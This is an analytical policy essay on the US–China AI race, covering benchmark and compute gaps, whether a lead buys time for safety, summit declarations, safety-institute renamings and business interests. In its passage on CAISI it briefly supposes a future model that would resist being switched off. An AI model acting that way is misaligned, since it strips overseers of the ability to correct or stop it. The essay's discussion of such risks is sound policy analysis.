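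Test scores make the gap look smaller. On the LiveBench ranking of language models, the research service Bloomberg Intelligence found an average gap of 10% to 15% over the preceding 12 months, then 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). South Korea's Electronic Times reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth in October on another index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model (박, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 2026).

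A gap of six months and a gap of 3% can both be right. Six months is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, and 3% is how much better American models do on a particular set of questions. When models can already answer most of the questions, half a year of progress may add only a few points. The measured gap also changes from month to month, because scores jump whenever a company releases a new model. Public rankings leave out any models that laboratories have not released.

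The gap also varies by ability. In July 2026 the American and British governments' AI testing institutes published results for Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same Chinese company, Moonshot. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall on hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack.

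Three months later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Yet a DeepSeek model came second overall in another cybersecurity ranking that month, which the Electronic Times also reported. Assessing how dangerous Chinese models are therefore requires tests of the particular danger, because a general score could make a model look almost level with American models when it is far behind at hacking, or the reverse.

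#### Chips and data centres

The gap in compute is much wider. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they arrived at the figure:

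1. They bought satellite images and looked for buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI chips. Four qualified. They left out one whole zone of the site because it had too few cooling towers.
2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated how much heat the four buildings could get rid of, and so how much power their computers could use. The total was 286 megawatts.
3. They judged that three of the buildings were operating, partly from water vapour above a cooling tower and from blurred fans that must have been turning.
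4. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. They converted these into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100. The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the range for Horinger is roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028, and they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

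National estimates, which a comparison of two sites can't replace, also show the United States ahead. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the figure at nine times. China's electricity boom could help narrow the gap, as Yew and Wen (2026) point out in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, but power is of limited use without good chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

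However, Chinese companies can use more compute than China has at home, because they rent foreign data centres over the internet. This rented capacity amounts to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, 12 times the estimate for Horinger. It could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post. Washington might be able to cut some of it off, which makes it less dependable in a crisis than a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

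RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. The prediction about models now looks too early. The one about compute has held up better, and it matters for how much a lead can improve safety.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of losing control was a reason to race. With a healthy lead, he wrote, the United States could "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing to work on safety during an intelligence explosion, an option that a country barely ahead would not have. The United States could then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

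For this to work, the lead has to be long enough to be useful, and the rival must not be able to erase it by spying. The leading country has to be willing to use up its lead, and the rival has to wait while it does.

The estimates above put the United States six to nine months ahead of China. It could use three to six of those months for precautions and still be at least three months ahead. That would be enough time to test a new model thoroughly or improve security at the laboratories, but it might not be enough to solve a research problem that nobody knows how to solve. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A single company can lose a good part of the national lead through its own accidents, so some precautions may save more time than they take.

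#### How long a lead lasts

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that giving up safety rules to stay ahead makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down a great deal, and getting ahead without them makes the country safer. It rejects all three assumptions. It disputes the first by citing test results in which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It disputes the second by pointing to car makers, which survived environmental standards and produced better cars.

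The test results are weaker evidence than they look, because how fast a lead disappears depends on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence later measured gaps of 10% to 15% on a different ranking. The lead in compute hasn't disappeared.

The weakest step in the article's argument is the claim that good rules barely slow innovation. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental regulation, as the article acknowledges in a footnote, and car makers had years to adapt. If a laboratory must test a model for two extra months, it loses a third of a six-month lead. The article's conclusion needs only the more modest claim that preventing accidents through testing is worth more than two months of lead.

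China could erase the American lead much faster by copying American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal their weights, and he says American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state.

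Distillation and theft affect a pause differently, though. A company that learns mainly by distilling its rival's models has less to learn when the rival stops releasing better ones. To the extent that the committee is right, an American slowdown would also slow China. Theft of an unreleased American model is worse, because the thief catches up immediately and can continue from there. A leader that wants to use its lead to work on safety should therefore probably improve its security first.

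#### Whether the leader would spend it

Whether a lead gives the United States time to work on safety may depend on who is in office at the time. In his September speech, Bessent said that nothing else matters if China wins, which implies that no gain in safety justifies a greater chance of a Chinese victory. He also believes that China is willing to discuss AI only because the United States is ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". Sullivan, by contrast, warned that the effort to stay ahead should not compromise safety.

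*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is sceptical that the United States would slow down, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Like most race models, the paper assumes that precautions slow developers down. It adds that a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and that the United States might lose the race or provoke a war. Since China doesn't appear to be racing yet, the paper recommends that the United States avoid provoking China and work on safety, alone and with others.

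That last step is the weakest. China's public behaviour is poor evidence of what its laboratories would do with ten times as many chips, and a government planning a race for superintelligence might well keep quiet about it. Still, the advice doesn't depend entirely on China's intentions, because safety research that the United States does by itself is useful even if China is racing.

Another obstacle is that individual companies usually decide whether to slow down, even though the lead is the country's. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, with Google close behind. None of these companies was six months ahead of the others. A company that stopped for three months would lose its place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. The heads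 of several American companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called in September for a slower pace at the frontier.

#### Spending compute instead of months

To address the short lead in models, Parrack proposes "pacing", which means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories devote to it, while continuing to put AI to use. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American laboratory could match the Chinese laboratory's pace with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

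The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and China puts half a unit into research. If the United States also puts half a unit into research, it has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Even with equally good models, the United States could run many more AI workers, including ones that defend its computer networks.

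This is a stronger argument than the one about a lead in months, because China can't copy a data centre by asking a model questions. But American compute belongs to several competing companies, and Parrack considers that China might pool its compute while the United States doesn't. If each American company insisted on matching the whole Chinese effort, the surplus would shrink. The argument also depends on export controls holding and on the amount of compute mattering more than new ideas. If a Chinese laboratory discovered a much more efficient way to train models, an American cap on research compute could become a serious disadvantage.

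#### Whether the rival would wait

Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead is unsafe under the usual premises of a race, which are that AI will give a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. If Beijing thinks the United States is about to gain the power to disarm it, a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories may look less risky than waiting. Good security would stop China from erasing the American lead by stealing the technology, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

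Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but that is unlikely with projects so large. Or China might believe that it can still win, but then the race is close and leaves no spare time for safety. If they are right, the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work is the kind most likely to provoke an attack. An American victory would also be dangerous, because the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country.

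The prediction of war is open to doubt. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players in a game don't face real nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It says an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

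The argument is also weaker against people who want an ordinary economic or technological lead, since they don't share its first premise. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this more modest aim was still the dominant one in American politics when they wrote.

One of their examples illustrates their case for cooperation. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which Washington considers just as bad, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if Washington still didn't fully trust Beijing.

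The weakest step is the claim that each side could tell whether the other was keeping such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But companies also build very large data centres for their commercial models, and several hope that the successors of those models will be superintelligent. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would be even harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less compute.

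## How governments have presented AI as an opportunity or a risk

Two governments are unlikely to agree to limit AI unless officials on both sides think it might need limiting. How leaders talk about AI is some evidence of what they think, although they also choose their words to please voters and foreign audiences.

Official documents tend to present AI in one of three ways, or framings: as a source of growth and national strength (opportunity), as a source of harm (risk), or as a contest in which the main danger is a rival's lead (fear of losing). Suppose a company builds a model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software. Officials would probably treat it differently under each framing:

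| | Opportunity | Risk | Fear of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | Economic and technology ministries | Regulators and safety agencies | Defence and trade officials |
| **What looks reasonable** | Help for companies that want to use the model | Tests before release and limits on access | Faster development at home and export controls |
| **What counts as failure** | Hardly anyone uses it | Criminals use it to shut down a hospital | The rival builds a better one first |

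In both the fear-of-losing framing and the risk framing, officials warn of a grave danger and say there is little time. But a more powerful model is a reason to be careful if the danger is the technology, and a reason to hurry if the danger is the rival. Asia Times reported that when President Trump confirmed in July 2026 that he would discuss AI with President Xi, he also said that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win".

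Most governments present AI as both an opportunity and a risk, sometimes within one department. In July 2026 the British government moved AI strategy and the use of AI in public services to the Cabinet Office, along with its AI Security Institute, which tests models for serious dangers. The government also set up a taskforce to "unlock the opportunities" of AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. Moving the institute puts the people who test models closer to the prime minister, but also alongside officials whose job is to get AI into use quickly.

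### Four summits in three years

Governments held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The word "safety" disappeared from the titles after the first summit and from the declarations a little later. The table shows how often three words occur in the main text of each declaration, including plurals and compounds such as "risk-based".

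| Summit | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Opportunity" | US backed it | China backed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 18 | 12 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 4 | 8 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 1 | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley text is the longest of the four, but not by enough to explain the fall.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged AI's "enormous global opportunities" but wrote mostly about its dangers. They said frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people fail to control them, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to identify shared risks and develop domestic policies to address them.

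Even then, people who presented AI as a risk disagreed about which risks mattered. US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the American embassy during the summit. *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, a White House collection of headlines, includes "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris".

In Seoul, leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) no longer contains the word "catastrophic", although it includes practical plans for safety institutes to work together. It also refers to a separate set of safety commitments by AI companies, so some of the work on risk had moved into other documents. But the group had shrunk to ten countries and the EU, without China. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted another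 statement, and China is not on that list either ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024).

The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) commends the two earlier summits for their work on safety. It mentions risk only in relation to the integrity of information, and doesn't mention the frontier models that had worried governments at Bletchley. Its priorities are access to AI, jobs, energy use, open models and avoiding market concentration.

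Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

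Vance also used the speech to promise that he would stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", and he warned other countries that buying technology from authoritarian regimes meant chaining themselves to a master. He presented American AI as an opportunity while appealing to the fear of losing to rivals, and he treated precautions against China as necessary even though he considered precautions at home a mistake.

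China and 57 other countries signed the statement in Paris, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, but the United States and Britain didn't. The statement expresses almost no alarm about AI, so alarm is unlikely to have been Washington's objection. Vance's complaints about foreign regulation suggest that Washington objected more to the statement's support for international governance. Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

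The New Delhi declaration attracted far more support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as signatories, including the United States, China and Britain, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. In a passage on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security and of voluntary industry measures. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

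The United States and China both backed the declaration with the most risk language and the one with no risk language. Such language evidently doesn't stop either country from backing a declaration, at least when the declaration creates no legal duties. The American position changed most between Bletchley and Paris, a period in which the United States also changed presidents.

### New names for the safety institutes

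Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The release also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to look for ways to use AI in public services.

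Loss of control remained part of the institute's work. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that work would not change. Ten days later the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). *Computing* therefore overstated the change when it concluded that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech.

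The United States made a deeper change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models but focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival countries' systems, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

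Focusing on demonstrable risks keeps a small agency from spending its time on speculation. Some dangers, though, are hard to demonstrate before they happen. A laboratory can measure whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but it is much harder to measure whether a future model would resist being switched off. The statement doesn't include loss of control among its examples.

Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In December 2025 the international network of safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability, while "security" implies a competitive advantage.

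That fits CAISI's new duties better than it fits the British institute. A biological weapon made with AI would be dangerous to both countries whichever word their governments used. The two institutes also kept testing models together, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Such tests are easy to justify whether a government is worried about AI's risks or about losing to a rival, because they show both how dangerous a model is and how far the rival has got.

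### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put safety first. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Three days later he replaced it with an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which presented Biden's safeguards as barriers.

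The administration followed in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It told agencies to promote American AI around the world and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, but it kept some work on risk, including government tests of frontier models for dangers to national security. Li reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

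#### Mythos and the return of risk

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so they could use it to secure their software. The model's abilities alarmed officials in Washington.

Officials could take the danger of AI hacking seriously without returning to the language of 2023. Hacking was already on CAISI's list of demonstrable risks, and a government that distrusts predictions about runaway AI can still understand a model that breaks into computers. Officials could conclude from Mythos that such models need careful control, or that the United States had to stay ahead because China would soon have one too. Treasury Secretary Bessent drew the second conclusion in November, when he called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, even though he was also in charge of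 the talks with Beijing.

How much Mythos contributed to those talks is uncertain. The two presidents agreed to hold them in May, a month after Anthropic's announcement, and the planned agenda included AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But cheap and capable Chinese models were also appearing, and Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, thought Trump was making a tactical gesture before the midterm elections. Asia Times reported these views before the talks, and they are opinions rather than evidence of what American officials thought.

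US federal policy changed less at home than in diplomacy. According to a commentary summarised by Caixin Global, the federal government relies on frontier developers to cooperate voluntarily on cybersecurity and avoids mandatory filing, licensing or approval before release. California and New York have gone further with binding laws on frontier models. The federal government has framed AI around the fear of losing to China, and its binding rules have mostly targeted China, above all through the chip export controls that began in October 2022.

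#### Talks without guardrails

In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a hoax on his social network, Truth Social. He then rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice. He also renamed AI "super intelligence", a term that official American documents will use, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

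Trump conceded that every major technology brings challenges, but he compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone with people who, he said, had predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years (Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The comparison implied that believing the AI warnings would be a mistake because the earlier ones were false alarms. Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the debate with a call for "responsible pacing" of AI. A new UN scientific report had found a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight Trump had just rejected, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

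Two days later Xi came to the White House. Hours before they met, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes this post and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting. According to that account, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

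A justice department is an odd choice of safeguard because prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law, while the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley require action before a model is released. If humans lost control of an AI system, there might be no one to prosecute. Prosecution could still discourage some misuse by people within reach of American courts.

Trump took the same position in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, though he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, according to the Chinese account of their meeting, Xi again called for cooperation. It does not describe any specific safety mechanism that the two leaders agreed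 on at the meeting.

In both months, Beijing published the warmest words about cooperation attributed to Trump, and it had its own reasons to do so. But he did agree in September to an incident channel, which is consistent with his public statements because a direct line for warnings places no rule on American companies and involves no international regulator. His objections apply fully to binding limits under a global body but much less to exchanges between two governments. However, a president who tells voters that fears of AI are a hoax will find it harder to explain later why the country should accept a limit that requires it to give something up.

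### China

Chinese officials usually mention "development" and "security" together and say that a country needs both. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. It can refer to an industrial robot that injures a worker, a cyberattack on a power grid or online content that threatens the Communist Party's authority. So when Chinese and American officials agree that "AI safety" matters, they may mean different things. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have published a joint glossary of AI terms to reduce misunderstandings, and Li considers it more precise than anything the American government has produced on the subject.

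Pairing development with security also lets the Chinese government shift its emphasis between them while keeping the same slogan. The Caixin commentary traces the idea of developing the industry and its safeguards in parallel to a 2017 State Council plan. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which gives equal weight to development and security and calls for human control of AI and testing according to the level of risk. It also opposes technological monopolies and barriers that prevent other countries from developing AI. The United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment that month, so this objection was partly a complaint about Washington.

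In July 2025, three days after the United States released its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The Chinese plan combines risk assessment and safety standards with digital infrastructure and help for developing countries. Its title, unlike the American one, does not mention competition. At APEC that autumn, Xi Jinping promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

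At home, China puts development first. The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council set out in August 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. When AI is framed as an opportunity, a ministry that misses these targets has failed. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage had always been its factories and industries, not building the largest model.

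In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the same conference where China formed its AI partnerships with countries of the Global South. China is offering both safety and growth to countries that fear the United States and its companies will leave them behind. In his White House talks that September, Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that China and the United States should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". The second remark looks like an objection to export controls, which Chinese diplomacy often combines with warnings about risk.

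Li describes the American and Chinese positions at the Security Council in September 2025 as a reversal of the roles the two countries played two years earlier. The United States did reverse its position, but China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration and issued its own governance initiative in 2023, so its language has been fairly steady. China now has less competition as an advocate of AI governance.

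#### Where the language has led to rules

The Chinese government also regulates AI risks at home, which makes its talk of risk harder to dismiss as diplomacy. According to the Caixin commentary, companies in China must file their algorithms with the authorities, carry out safety assessments and label AI-generated content, and some work needs an ethics review. The commentary describes these rules as effective against malicious use and technical failures, but less developed for problems such as job losses.

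China's rules are better evidence that Beijing is willing to restrain companies than that it shares every concern about frontier AI. Several of them deal with what AI systems tell the public, which matters to a government that censors the internet regardless of whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. China already has officials who can demand a test and delay a product, which is useful for joint risk management. The risk language in its international initiatives has produced much less. A call for human control commits China to nothing until someone specifies which systems it applies to and what developers must do.

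### What studies of official language have found

Researchers have tried to get beyond individual speeches by reading many documents in the same way. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) analyses 44 American and Chinese primary documents. Its researchers coded which risks each document raises and which kinds of governance it favours. They then graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic:

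- Strong overlap means that the two countries' documents consistently agree.
- Moderate overlap means partial agreement with notable differences.
- Weak overlap means that they differ fundamentally in understanding or emphasis.

The researchers discuss only the topics with strong or moderate overlap, because they wanted to find subjects for talks. This suits their purpose, but the results would overstate agreement if read as a summary of official opinion. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance (2024)* has a similar limitation. It examines statements about the most powerful AI and the most extreme risks, such as AI that escapes human control, so it can't show how often officials mention such risks compared with jobs or growth.

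Studies of more countries suggest that governments usually present AI as an opportunity. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies (2025)* identifies 12 strategic objectives in national AI strategies and finds that economic competitiveness and scientific leadership are central. National security objectives are most prominent in the strategies of the United States, China and countries aligned with them. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation? (2026)* classifies the tone of African national strategies as enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious, and rates their emphasis on development and on safety. All of these strategies present AI as a means of development, and risk generally comes second. Nigeria links AI to becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. These are among the countries China hopes to attract, which may help explain why it emphasises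 development so much in its global initiatives.

*Strategic AI Governance (2024)* describes an earlier analysis of 14 policy documents that China, the United States, France and Germany published between 2017 and 2021. The documents used similar narratives about leadership, opportunities and national paths. On that evidence, Bletchley's focus on risk was the exception, and the later summits look partly like a return to the earlier emphasis on opportunity.

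Word counts can be misleading as a measure of how the summit declarations present AI, although they are more objective than judgments of tone. "Opportunity" appears three times in the Bletchley declaration and only once in the New Delhi declaration, even though the latter is almost entirely about benefits and mostly uses "potential" and "promise" instead. Counts of "risk" are just as hard to interpret, because they include "risk-based", which governments often use to argue for lighter rules on most products. When Bessent said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", he was arguing for speed, so counting his speech as risk language would reverse his meaning.

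Counting words also does not show whether anyone has to act on them. The 18 mentions of risk at Bletchley did not oblige any company to test a model, but Chinese companies must carry out safety assessments under a policy that puts development first.

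## Whether business interests favour the opportunity framing

Most governments present AI mainly as an opportunity, and companies that sell it have good commercial reasons to agree. A government that expects growth from AI is likely to buy it from these companies, help them build data centres and hesitate to restrict them. But the companies' interests differ. Some make money by selling to China and others by keeping Chinese competitors out, and the head of one of the most successful wants AI development to slow down.

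### What each kind of business stands to gain

The table shows what each kind of business can expect from the three framings, judging only by how it makes its money.

| Business | Opportunity | Risk | Fear of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers (US) | More customers and investment | Tests and delays, which may hurt smaller competitors more | Public support and protection from Chinese competitors |
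| Chip makers (US) | More sales everywhere | Fewer sales if governments limit compute | Loss of the Chinese market |
| Cloud companies (US) | More demand for data centres | Duties to check customers, limits on large training runs | Government contracts, but fewer foreign customers |
| Investors | Higher valuations | Lower valuations, except for safety and security companies | Depends on what they own |
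| Firms that use AI | Subsidies and cheap tools | More reliable tools at higher prices | Loss of cheap foreign models |
| Insurers | More activity to insure | More demand for cover and better data on accidents | Little direct effect |
| Publishers of open models | Wide adoption | Rules they may be unable to follow | Support as a national alternative, or blame for helping the rival |
| Chinese AI companies | State support and foreign customers | Tests at home and distrust abroad | Loss of American chips and markets |

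The sharpest conflict is between chip makers and American model developers. Chip makers want as many customers as possible, so they do better when officials see AI as a source of growth for everyone than when officials see chips as weapons in a contest with China. A developer that can't get enough chips may gain twice from export controls, because its Chinese competitors get fewer chips and American buyers may get more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) includes chip export controls among the measures that Anthropic (his company) and other safety advocates have promoted, and says such measures keep options open. Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated reason both favour export controls, so its support alone doesn't show which matters more.

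Cloud companies can also have different interests from the chip makers that supply them. In 2025 American senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China. Nvidia opposed it. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported it. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill.

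Firms that use AI have less reason than developers to care who is ahead. A small manufacturer that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers saves money, and a ban on Chinese models would force it to pay an American supplier. As a customer, it wants competition between suppliers and products that work.

Insurers can profit from covering a danger if they can estimate how often it will happen and how much it will cost. They can do this for factory fires but not yet for AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Such insurers would benefit from rules that make companies report accidents, and they have little reason to care whether the United States or China is ahead. They may fear a single fault in a widely used model more than many unrelated accidents, because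 thousands of customers could claim at once.

Publishers of open models have a particular problem with the risk framing. If a developer finds that criminals are misusing a closed model, it can block their accounts or withdraw the model. A publisher can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so a rule requiring developers to withdraw a dangerous model might amount to a ban on open publication. American publishers can appeal to the fear of losing to China by arguing that if they stop, developers around the world will build on Chinese models instead.

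Chinese companies also have conflicting interests. Alibaba and DeepSeek lose from American export controls because they need good chips. Huawei, which sells its own AI chips, gains because the controls protect it from its strongest competitor. American talk of rivalry can therefore create a Chinese industry with an interest in keeping the controls, even while Beijing complains about them.

Business interests also affect which forms of joint risk management companies are likely to resist. A channel for governments to communicate about AI incidents would burden most companies very little, unless it required them to report embarrassing accidents. A limit on training compute would directly hurt chip makers and cloud companies. It would also hold back a developer that wants to overtake its competitors, but it might suit one that is already ahead.

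### How companies seek influence

#### The consultation on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 responses. Some came from large companies, whose requests can be compared with the plan released in July.

| Request | Companies asking | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Easier permits or more power for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Adopted |
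| Government tests of models for national security risks | Anthropic | Adopted, without a general duty to take the tests |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly adopted: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Stronger controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Partly adopted: better enforcement and checks on where chips are |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google | Left out |

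Companies were most successful with the request that they shared and that burdened none of them. But the administration had promised in January to remove barriers to AI, before it read any submissions, and it also wanted more energy production for its own reasons. A match between a request and a policy shows that both sides wanted the same thing, without showing that one persuaded the other.

In its submission, OpenAI also used the fear of losing to China to argue for a rule that would have saved AI companies money at home. It claimed that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use data freely while American companies lacked the right to train on copyrighted works. The likely losers from this request were publishers and authors, most of them American.

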